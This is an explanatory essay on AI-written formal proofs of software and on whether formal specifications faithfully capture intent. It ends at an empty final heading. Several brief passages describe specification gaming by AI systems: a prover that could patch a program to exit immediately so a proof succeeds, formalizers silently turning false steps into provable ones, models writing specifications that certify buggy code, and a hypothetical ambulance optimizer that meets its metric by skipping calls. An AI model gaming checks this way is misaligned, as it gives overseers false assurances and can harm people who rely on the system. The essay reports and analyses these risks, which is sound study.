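Writing specifications for 123 libraries by hand would have taken a long time, so the team reused fuzz tests that developers had already written. Fuzz testing runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects. Each project supplies a harness, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The harness for an image library, for example, might have the library open the bytes as an image file.

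Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turns a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a relatively simple family of processors.
2. The compiler also inserts checks called sanitizers. These stop the program if it touches memory that it shouldn't, or does something whose result the C language leaves undefined. Errors that might otherwise go unnoticed therefore become crashes.
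3. A tool combines the program with formal descriptions of a RISC-V processor and of how Linux runs a program, and generates the statement to be proved. Nobody writes any part of the statement by hand.
4. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

The statement is roughly this:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, every memory layout and every response that the modelled Linux can give, the program exits normally when run on x.

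A fuzz test checks the same claim for one x at a time. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover a noticeable fraction of them. Some of the bugs the proofs exposed appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long, and a fuzzer would probably never try such an input. The 64 MB limit is a setting that the team could raise by regenerating the statement and repeating the proof.

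Some harnesses check for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original. A proof that this harness never fails also proves that compression loses no data, at least for inputs under the limit.

Working on machine code makes the proofs longer, but unlike the original seL4 proof, they don't have to assume that the compiler works correctly. The method also works for any language that compiles to machine code.

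The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for a program of about 18,000 machine instructions is around 600,000 lines long. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines, but 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would total only about 143 million.

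### Bugs, patches and stronger properties

When Claude ran into a bug, the theorem was false, so Claude patched the library and proved a new statement that the tool generated about the patched program. An agent rewarded for finished proofs could exploit this by patching a program to exit immediately, because such a program never crashes. To discourage this, the team penalised patches and gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected. It also logged and audited every patch.

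The project found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. When a program had to be patched for a proof to work, the guarantee applies only to the patched version. Anthropic published the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the statements Claude could not prove. Lim and colleagues found released proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries, so outsiders can recheck the proofs for about a quarter of the libraries.

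Two further experiments went beyond proving the absence of crashes. In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib data format. This is a much stronger kind of claim, because a decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would never crash but would violate the standard.

In the second, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. The team also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both this interpreter and the real CPython. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves around 850 programs where they differed, and that the differences were known edge cases.

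In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, then proved theorems about the copy. A function counted as finished only after a second agent had reviewed it. By November the agents had finished 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, and the work had led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

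Only testing connects the Lean copies to the C code, so the project is better at finding bugs than at showing that a function has none left.

### One path through a library

The weakness of the fuzz-test method is that developers wrote the harnesses to feed bytes into a library quickly, not to describe how people use it. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small made-up library.

The library lets a program open a block of data, read it in pieces and close it. It holds the block's n bytes and tracks the position p that the program has reached. A read should return at most n − p bytes, the number left, but the faulty library allows up to n.

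Suppose the data is n = 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice. The first read returns the first 40 bytes and sets p to 40. The second should return the remaining 24, but because p is less than n, the library copies another 40 bytes, the last 16 of which lie beyond the end of the data. An attacker might use a bug like this to read secrets from memory.

The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. On the first read p = 0, so n − p equals n and the bug has no effect. The theorem about this harness is therefore true, and a prover will prove it without finding the bug.

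Lim and colleagues propose a different harness, which treats its input as a list of instructions for using the library. One pair of bytes might mean "open" and the next "read 40 bytes". The harness skips any call that the library's rules forbid, such as reading before opening. Every legal sequence of calls then corresponds to some input, so a theorem about all inputs covers every program that uses the library properly. For the faulty library this theorem is false, and trying to prove it would expose the bug.

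They used AI agents to build such harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries with released proofs, then reviewed the results by hand. On average, the new harnesses call 89.3% of a library's public functions, compared with 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses. For cJSON, a library that reads and writes JSON data, the fuzz harness calls only 6.5% of the public functions.

The percentages are a rough guide to what the proofs cover. They count only the functions that the harness calls directly, and a single call to a parser may run much of the library's code, so the proofs probably cover more code than 22.1% suggests. But a high percentage doesn't mean that the harness tests different ways of using the library. In the made-up example, the fuzz harness calls all three functions (100%) and still misses the bug.

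Lim and colleagues have released the new harnesses as challenges but have not proved the theorems about them. Those theorems will be harder to prove than the ones about fuzz harnesses. A fuzz harness makes a fixed series of calls from the same starting state, so a prover can follow it step by step. The new harnesses allow any number of calls, so the prover needs an invariant that holds after every legal call. In the example, the invariant is p ≤ n, which the faulty library breaks. Invariants for real libraries must describe complicated structures in memory, and a proof about machine code must express them in terms of bytes and addresses.

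### Signal's encryption

A private messaging app could send every message unencrypted without ever crashing, so Google DeepMind had to prove a different kind of property when it tested AlphaProof Code, a system of proof-writing agents, on the protocol behind the messenger Signal. In *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that the agents verified the protocol's core cryptographic protections down to the level of machine instructions.

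The machine-code level matters because an implementation of a secure protocol can still be insecure. For example, the design may require a program to accept a message only after checking its signature, while the code skips the check in one rare case. A proof about the design would still be valid despite this flaw.

*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that human experts decided what the agents should prove, and the agents wrote the proofs. Five people worked on the project for four weeks. The result has about 6.5 million lines of Lean, although DeepMind's own announcement says only "over three million". It depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which is 0.4% of the total but three times the length of seL4's C code.

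DeepMind tested whether its specification could distinguish a secure program from an insecure one. It reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program was insecure. This rules out the worst flaw, a specification so weak that any program would satisfy it. A proof of insecurity is also more useful than a failed attempt to prove security, which can happen even when the program is secure. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the specification could still miss other kinds.

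According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers only a test program that sets up sessions and exchanges messages between two people, not the rest of Signal's library. It therefore doesn't cover group chats or the phone that displays the messages. Proofs about encryption also normally assume that attackers can't solve certain mathematical problems quickly. If someone found a fast method, the messages would no longer be safe, even though the proof would remain valid.

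DeepMind published the proof files (Newzroom dot Africa, *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security*, 2026), so others can rerun the check and examine the assumptions. A separate public project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the protocol and its source code in Lean. Its partners are Signal, Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, according to a June 2026 presentation (Lean FRO, 2026). Tegmark co-wrote *Provably safe systems*. If both efforts succeed, people will be able to compare two teams' specifications of the same protocol, and any disagreement between them would be worth investigating.

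### Processors that people use

Few people run the 123 libraries on RISC-V processors. Most laptops and servers use x86 processors, which have a much more complicated instruction set. In October the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof about a complete run of an x86 Linux program built with glibc, the usual C standard library.

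*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) illustrates how much harder this is. Before a program reaches its own code, glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used. One step in this setup compares two pieces of text. In musl, the comparison takes 14 instructions with four branches. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it heavily for speed.

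The team began in mid-September and published on 30 October. It used AI models guided by human experts, and wrote its model of x86 in Lean. The proof covers every run of the program, from when Linux starts it until it exits, including its memory use, input and output.

The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It also allows a run to crash during glibc's preparation, as long as the run hasn't printed anything it shouldn't. A program that crashed every time before reaching its own code would therefore satisfy the theorem. Ruling that out for a given machine requires a test, though running the program once is enough.

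The result also assumes that the processor matches the one in Zellic's development system, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Zellic describes the release as a research preview. The release shows that proofs about x86 programs are possible, but it doesn't yet show that anyone can produce them for 123 libraries in a few weeks.

### Programs written to be verified

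All these projects started from existing software. For lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, AI agents instead wrote a new program together with its proof. The main theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

The round-trip theorem covers only compressed data that the library itself produced, so it doesn't establish how the library handles a damaged or malicious file. It also doesn't require any compression, since a program that copied its input unchanged would satisfy it.

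kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes what happened when somebody fuzzed the verified library. Two bugs turned up. One allowed an attacker to make the program unusable, and it was in a part for which nobody had written a specification. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. No proof was wrong in either case. A proof about machine code would have had to cover the runtime too, which is a good argument for the longer proofs that Anthropic, DeepMind and Zellic chose.

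A larger experiment by Tobias Philipp gave similar results. A coding agent under human supervision wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. It used SPARK, a programming language with its own verification tool, which proved 49,280 separate conditions. According to *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026), supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying the code by hand would have. However, the proofs did not catch several critical defects.

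### Where people still did the work

The fuzz-test project needed little human input for each library because the property it proved was simple and a tool could write it down. Projects with more ambitious statements needed more human help, most clearly the proof about xv6, a small operating system, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026).

The xv6 theorem concerns the whole machine. If a user types "echo hello world", for example, the system can print only "hello world" in response. To prove this, the researchers had to deal with several processor cores sharing memory and with devices that can interrupt at any moment. Anthropic and Theorem had avoided these complications by considering only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time.

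Claude Code wrote most of the proof, but the researchers planned it in detail and helped design its intermediate layers. Their prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper. The project took 102 days, including the time spent developing the method. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal description of RISC-V that the proof relied on.

*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports on a project on liblzma, another compression library. Agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions, but here too people kept authority over the models and specifications. When a specification had to change, a person approved the change and the agents updated the proofs. This is slower than generating statements automatically, but it stops agents from weakening what they have to prove.

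### Proof lines per line of code

In the Anthropic and Theorem project, the proof for cJSON has about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of code, or roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. The human-written seL4 proof has 23 lines per line of code. The two ratios measure different things, so the roughly 70-fold difference between them is not evidence that AI needs that much more proof than people do.

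| Program | Lines of proof | Lines of code | Proof lines per line of code | Proof lines per machine instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 200,000 | 8,700 | 23 | (proof is about C code) |
| xv6 | 1.6 million | 6,657 | 240 | 183 |
| cJSON | 630,000 | 391 | 1,600 | (no count) |
| Typical program in the same project | 600,000 | (varies) | (varies) | 33 |

The ratio depends heavily on which code we count. Lim and colleagues count 4,002 lines in all of cJSON, so the 391 lines must be only part of it. Dividing by the whole library's line count would give 157 instead of 1,600, but the proof doesn't cover the whole library.

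The 391 lines also leave out most of the code the proof had to cover. A typical program in the project has 18,000 instructions. If the cJSON program is about that size, it has 46 instructions for each of those lines, compared with 1.3 per line in xv6. Most of its instructions must therefore come from other code, such as the standard C library and the sanitizers' checks. Per instruction, the typical proof in the project is less than a fifth as long as the xv6 proof.

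The theorems also differ in two ways that no single ratio can account for. The seL4 proof establishes much more than the absence of crashes, but it stops at the C code, whereas the cJSON proof continues down to the machine instructions.

Finally, people had to write every line of the seL4 proof, so they had a much stronger reason than agents do to keep it short. The proof-shortening method that did well on small verified programs cut AI-written text by about half, which suggests that some of the 630,000 lines are padding. Agents may also have proved the same facts about shared code more than once, since Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs between libraries as future work.

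The length of an AI-written proof is a poor measure of the human effort behind it. People wrote the seL4 proof at about 10,000 lines per person-year. At that pace the 6.5 million lines about Signal would have taken 650 person-years, but five people finished the project in four weeks. Earlier estimates of which programs to prioritize for verification assumed that effort grows in proportion to proof length. This no longer holds for human labour, though it may still hold for the cost of computing.

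### How practical this is

A well-equipped team can now practically prove that a small C library doesn't crash under a given test. A developer who already has a fuzz test doesn't need to write anything new. Proving deeper properties is practical for a few important programs, such as Signal's encryption, if experts can spend weeks on the statements to be proved and the formal models. Five years ago, either kind of proof would have been a major research project.

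None of the projects quite does what would matter most to engineers, which is to verify a large, unfamiliar system against a checked specification without being given an outline of the proof. In the fuzz-test project, Claude worked without an outline, but only on a simple property and one path through each library. The xv6 proof covers a whole system, but people supplied the plan. The Signal proof comes closest, though it covers only a selected part of the code.

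There is also little evidence yet about keeping proofs up to date. When Claude patched a library, it had to prove a new statement about the new version, so agents can handle at least small changes. But a bug fix is usually a few lines long, while a new release may change how a library stores its data, and then many of the old invariants no longer apply. A team that releases software every week would need to know how much of the proof still holds after each release and how much work it would take to repair the rest.

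The guarantees also don't cover all the conditions in which people use the software. OpenNET lists what the fuzz-test proofs leave out, including errors that occur when several threads run at once, faults in real hardware, and dynamic linking, in which a program loads its libraries only when it starts. Most programs on an ordinary computer use dynamic linking, and many have several threads. The xv6 proof shows that agents can help verify multithreaded code, but only after people have worked out how to reason about it.

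Many serious bugs don't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules about how it should work. It notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A banking program that paid every transfer twice could pass a fuzz test no matter how long the test ran, and an agent could prove that the program never crashes. To catch the error, someone has to write down that each transfer should be paid once, and fuzz tests rarely include such rules.

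## Whether the formal statement says what people mean

A proof assistant checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement matches what people meant. For example, someone who wants a bank to pay each transfer once can make a mistake when writing that rule in formal language, and the proof assistant won't detect it. Mathematicians have the same problem, but it is usually milder because most famous theorems are short and use definitions that many people already share.

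### Statements in mathematics

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell whether a short statement is right. Buzzard wrote on Xena that any such reader would notice that the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem allows zeros.

Mistakes that make a statement trivial are harder to catch than mistakes that make it false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem, by which a continuous function f on a compact set K (for real numbers, a set that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum:

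- Version A: if K isn't empty, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- Version B is the same, but without the condition that K isn't empty.
- Version C: for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

Only version A is faithful. Version B is false because an empty set contains no x. A prover would fail to prove it, and someone would look into why. Version C is true of every function, continuous or not, because x can be y. A prover would prove it immediately, and someone might later cite it as if it were the real theorem.

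Some statements are too long to check at a glance. One project needed over 10,000 lines of Lean just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, because Mathlib lacks some of the definitions. Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, though they are much shorter than the 43.1-million-line proof.

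Buzzard thinks the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom proved it. If a mistake in the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, made it describe some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and no proof would exist.

This reasoning rules out only errors that remove a group. If an error wrongly added a group, every finite simple group would still be on the list and the proof would still go through. In the worst case, one entry might be so loosely defined that it covered every finite simple group, which would make the theorem trivial. But the agents wrote 43.1 million lines, which they would be very unlikely to have done if they had such a shortcut.

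Readers can also be mistaken about which theorem a formal proof covers. Of the 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 (13%) whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumes that any paper with Lean code has been checked would be wrong about this paper's main result.

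### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

OpenAI also proved in 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they use different arguments. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper contains an error. They argue only that the Lean proof doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

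One mismatch is in a lemma about solving an equation whose right-hand side is a function F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. Both proofs sum infinitely many terms, one for each frequency k. In the paper the terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof makes them shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, which requires one more derivative of F. The Lean lemma is therefore weaker than the paper's, but still strong enough to prove the theorem. The two proofs also bound the effect of pressure by different quantities, using different methods.

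A simpler example shows how such differences come about. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The proof factorized p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong and is negative at x = 0. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted this proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

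People who only want to know whether fluids can blow up in this way rely on the final statement and its definitions, so they don't need the two proofs to match. The mismatch matters to mathematicians who read the paper to learn the method or who want to reuse the stronger lemma. An engineer who wants a guarantee about a program also relies on the final statement and its definitions, so these findings give little reason to doubt verified software.

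Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program stops. Like the undecidability argument against safety checkers, their argument is about a method that would have to work on every possible text, and people can still agree on what a particular statement means.

### Silent correction

ChatGPT's repair of the bad proof was harmless because the theorem was true. The same tendency to fix errors is dangerous when the statement being translated is wrong. If a customer's requirements contradict each other, the customer needs to know, and a formal version that silently resolved the contradiction would hide it.

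Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, measured how often this happens without needing people to write the correct formal statements. Their method has four steps:

1. Take 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions to mathematical problems that experts had judged free of errors.
2. Have an AI model change each step slightly to make it false.
3. Have the system under test formalize both versions.
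4. Have a prover try to prove each formal statement and also to refute it.

If the prover refutes the formal version of a true step, the system introduced an error. A proof of the formal version of a false step means that the system silently corrected the step. These verdicts are reliable as long as the changed steps are false, and AI judges agreed that 97.8% of them were.

In one case, the original step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, which is correct because 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ. The changed version replaced 45 with 51. A formalization system called Kimina correctly made x a real number when it formalized the true step, but made x a natural number when it formalized the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal version of the false step is vacuously true and has a valid proof.

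In tests, four small models trained specifically to formalize mathematics often corrected false steps. Goedel was the most faithful of the four overall, followed by StepFun, Kimina and Herald. It was the best at formalizing true steps, but on the three harder sets of problems it also corrected false ones most often. The general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen Plus) corrected fewer errors than the specialized ones, and Claude and Gemini were more faithful than Goedel on every set.

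Cornish and colleagues suspect that training causes this, because a model that learns to produce provable statements is likely to learn to repair false ones too. When they introduced errors more crudely, for example by using a fixed rule to alter a number, the share of false steps that Goedel turned into provable statements rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder problems. The cruder errors were probably easier to recognise and fix.

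A good score doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a system could get a perfect score by turning every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1, discarding what the steps were about. Human judgments are therefore a useful complement. Experts judged that *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' written proofs in Lean, had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%).

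In 12 cases, the cause was Lean's error messages. For example, a student might multiply two matrices whose sizes don't fit. Lean rejects even the statement of such a step, so the model kept revising the statement until it compiled. This removed the student's mistake, although the system's instructions were to preserve mistakes. Feedback from Lean greatly improves proofs, as the results on software showed, but here it made the translation worse.

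### Specifications that verifiers accept

Unfaithful statements would do the most practical damage when they are about programs. In Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, a specification has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes acceptable outputs. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five AI models write specifications and proofs for 762 small programming tasks, using four workflows. Verus accepted just over half of the 13,716 results.

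One of the programs, min_sublist, takes a collection S of lists and returns a shortest one. A correct postcondition Q₀ has two parts:

- r, the result, is one of the lists in S.
- No list in S is shorter than r.

An AI model wrote a postcondition Q that requires r to be as short as the shortest list in S but doesn't require r to be in S. If S contains [1, 2] and [3], the right answer is [3], but Q also allows [9]. Q is too weak because it allows every output that satisfies the intended postcondition Q₀, as well as some that don't. A program that returned a list of zeros of the right length would satisfy Q. The program that Verus accepted may still return [3], but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

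The researchers ran three checks on 7,081 of the accepted specifications, and 42.3% passed all three.

| Check | What it looks for | Specifications flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Triviality | a proof that the specification allows no inputs, or allows any output | 104 |
| Examples | wrong verdicts on known correct outputs, wrong outputs or invalid inputs | 1,672 |
| Comparison | failure to prove that the specification is equivalent to a reference | 3,765 |

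Some of the other 57.7% may be correct, because a few had checks that never finished, and a failed comparison shows only that Verus couldn't prove the two specifications equivalent. About 45% of the flagged specifications had more definite evidence against them, such as an example they got wrong. These make up roughly 24% of all the accepted specifications. The true share of bad ones is therefore probably between a quarter and a half.

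Wang and colleagues also found likely defects in 36 of the 61 references they had picked out as suspicious. When they repaired one of the defective references, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed the comparison with it matched the repaired version.

Completely trivial specifications were rare, at about 1.5%. Specifications that require too little, like the one for min_sublist, were less common than ones that may require more than the reference. For 84% of the specifications that the comparison flagged, Verus failed to prove that they require no more than the reference does. Such a specification might cover extra inputs, for example, or guarantee more about the output. Some of these may be better than their references, since the reference that the researchers repaired had left out a guarantee. A higher acceptance rate did not always mean better specifications. With GPT-4o,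 the AutoVerus workflow got slightly more results accepted than a rival called StarVerus, but about 13% of its postconditions allowed any output, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder problem. Three models were given the written requirements and code for 903 C programs. Every program had a bug, which the models weren't told, so a faithful specification should make verification fail. Each model wrote such a specification for only about a quarter of the programs. This may underestimate the models' ability, because the automatic classification couldn't handle many of the more complicated specifications and the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning mode.

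GPT-5.5 wrote 33 specifications that a faulty program passed. In 27 of these cases, the specification described the faulty code's behaviour instead of the required behaviour. An engineer would have received a machine-checked proof that the bug was correct behaviour. Having the models work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before they saw the code made almost no difference (680 successes in 2,709 attempts, up from 676). Repeated revision raised the number of successes to 799, though GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision than without it.

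One example from the same study is more encouraging. The task is to count the cells in a diamond shape that starts as one cell and grows by adding all neighbouring cells. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the specification, and the proof was trivial. When it also saw the requirement, it wrote a definition much closer to the description:

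c(1) = 1, and c(n) = c(n − 1) + 4(n − 1) when n > 1.

The automatic verifier couldn't prove that the two agree, because the proof requires induction. The inductive step is one line of algebra: if c(n − 1) = 2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1, then adding 4(n − 1) gives 2n(n − 1) + 1. Current AI provers would find this easily. Proofs that are easy to get can therefore also improve specifications, because people can write a specification in whatever form is closest to what they mean and leave AI to prove that the code matches it.

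For much software, nobody has written down the requirements even in ordinary language. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest ways worked best. To find such a bug, a model has to work out which unwritten rule the program breaks, and the same ability would help it draft specifications. But a specification has to include every rule that matters, while finding a bug requires recovering only one.

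### From crashes to harm

Some properties are much harder to specify than others. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, such as memory safety, which every program should have, from those specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". The table divides these further and orders them from easiest to hardest to specify.

| Property | Where its exact meaning comes from | A typical gap |
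|---|---|---|
| The program doesn't crash | the rules of the language and the processor | the theorem covers only one way of using the program |
| It follows a published standard | a document that many programmers have implemented | the document is vague about an unusual case |
| It keeps messages secret | definitions from cryptography, plus a list of what attackers can do | an attacker does something that isn't on the list |
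| It does what its users want | the users, who may disagree and seldom write it down | nobody thought to mention a rule |
| It does no harm to people | no agreed source | harm takes a form that the definition leaves out |

Secrecy is harder than following a standard because nobody can judge it from a single run of the program. An encrypted message may look like noise and still reveal something. Cryptographers therefore define secrecy through a game. An attacker chooses two messages of equal length, the program encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. The encryption is secure if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

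P(the guess is right) ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is negligibly small. The messages have to be equally long because encryption usually doesn't hide length. So a program can meet this definition and still let an eavesdropper distinguish "yes" from a long letter. Cryptographers know about this gap and share the definition, much as mathematicians share Mathlib's. This is partly why experts could specify Signal's protections in a few weeks.

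Most of what users want has no such shared definition. Suppose a banking app receives two requests, a second apart, to pay the same person $50. The user may have tapped twice by accident, or may owe that person $100. The specification "pay each transfer once" doesn't distinguish these cases, because they look identical to the program. The developers have to choose a rule. For example, the app could attach a new number to each payment screen, and the bank could pay each number only once. That rule is easy to specify, but finding out whether it is what users want requires studying users.

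Harm is also hard to specify. Suppose an AI system dispatches ambulances. Some patients will die however well it works, so "no harm" has to mean something like no more deaths than under another method of dispatching. Someone has to choose that method and predict its results, so the specification depends on a world model of patients and traffic.

A city might instead choose something measurable, such as an average response time below eight minutes. Suppose that 90 of every 100 calls come from the centre and take 6 minutes each, while 10 come from remote areas and take 30. The average is (90 × 6 + 10 × 30) / 100 = 8.4 minutes, which is too slow. But if the system ignores two of the remote calls, the average over the 98 it answers is (90 × 6 + 8 × 30) / 98, or just under 8 minutes. The system then provably meets its specification by failing to send ambulances to two people who need them.

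The city can close this gap by requiring the system to answer every call, but a capable optimizer might find another, such as recording an arrival before the crew reaches the patient. Ordinary programs don't search for such gaps, so an AI system may need a more accurate specification than a compiler does.

### Where AI safety properties fall

AI safety properties range from easy to hard to specify formally. "This agent can't change files outside its folder" concerns the software around the AI model, and an engineer can specify it about as exactly as the absence of crashes. "The model's weights never leave the data centre" is more like secrecy. The model's answers have to leave and can carry information about the weights, so the specification must limit how much information gets out.

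"The system never deceives its users" and "the system never helps anyone make a weapon" belong near the bottom. Whether a message deceives depends on what the reader already believes, and whether it helps with a weapon depends on what the reader already knows and intends. The system's inputs and outputs contain none of this information. These properties also have no reference specification to compare against, and that comparison was the check that flagged the most problems in VerusEval.

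A system that never answers would satisfy both of these requirements, just as the empty-list program satisfied the first specification for sorting. People who want a useful assistant must also specify what counts as useful. Usefulness conflicts with safety because a pharmacist and a poisoner may ask the same question about the same drug.

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI can reply that they don't need a general definition of harm. A DNA synthesizer that refuses unsigned sequences has a short, exact specification, and a collection of such rules might prevent most of the worst outcomes. This is a good reason to start with narrow rules, but each rule blocks only the route to harm that its writers had in mind, and people still have to decide whether the rules together are enough.

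### Ways to catch a wrong specification

The safest course, where possible, is to reuse one specification for many programs. Anthropic and Theorem obtained guarantees about 123 libraries this way, because "doesn't crash" means the same thing for all of them. Programming languages can go further by enforcing a property in every program that compiles, as Rust does by preventing most memory errors. For AI systems, the equivalent is to prove general limits on what any agent can access, whatever its task. These general guarantees would not prevent a double payment or a deceptive answer.

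People can also test a specification much as they test a program, by running it on examples. VerusEval measured how well this works on 943 altered specifications, each provably stronger or weaker than a correct one. Its examples exposed 81.8% of the changes. For weakened postconditions, the kind of mistake in min_sublist, they exposed 334 of 415 and missed about one in five.

How well examples test a specification depends on which ones are chosen. To expose the mistake in min_sublist, a tester needs a wrong output of the right length, such as [9]. The faulty specification already rejects [1, 2], which is also wrong. Only 63.2% of the AI-written specifications that passed every available example were provably equivalent to the reference. DeepMind's test of its Signal specification was better targeted because it put back two old bugs that programmers had actually written into the code.

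Inexpensive provers make a stronger kind of check practical. A correct specification should imply certain facts, which AI can try to prove or disprove. For example, a correct specification of min_sublist implies that the result is one of the original lists. A prover that tried to derive this from the faulty version would fail, and might return [9] as a counterexample. It could also show that no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, which means the statement about 51 is vacuous.

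VerusEval's comparison with reference specifications is a check of this kind. It flagged all but six of the 1,672 specifications that the examples had flagged, and more than 2,000 others. For most of the others, the only evidence against them was that Verus's automatic prover had failed. A stronger prover could settle many of these cases by finding either a proof or a counterexample. But checks of this kind still depend on people thinking of the right consequences to test, and people are likely to overlook the same requirements they forgot to specify.

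Translating a specification back into ordinary language lets people who don't read formal text review it. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) automated part of this for 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules. An AI model formalized each rule, translated the result back into English and formalized that English again. A solver then checked whether the two formal versions were equivalent. If they weren't, the model tried to find and repair the faulty translation.

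Rules that still failed the check had drifted from their original meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. This is only moderately good evidence, because a small language model measured the drift by comparing each original rule with its back-translation. Amrollahi and colleagues also note that a rule can pass and still be wrong. Kimina's statement would probably pass, because "Let x be a natural number with 3ˣ = 5" survives translation into English and back, even though making x a natural number was the mistake. The solver would not detect this mistake, though a person who read the English version might.

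Bastounis and colleagues object that back-translation only moves the problem, because someone has to check that the new English text matches the formal one. They are right that it can't provide certainty. It can still catch independent mistakes, because an error in the first translation stays hidden only if the second contains a matching error. If the same model does both translations, though, it may misread a phrase the same way both times.

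AI models can also judge faithfulness directly. One study that Tolmach and Klaus cite found that AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications written for Verus. An overall verdict also gives a reviewer little help in finding the error. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a benchmark of 460 statements that links each phrase of the original to the formal text that expresses it. A judge that worked this way could flag "x is a natural number" as unsupported by the original. The paper's results suggest that AI models still find this hard when a phrase's meaning depends on context.

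### Testing specifications against a capable optimizer

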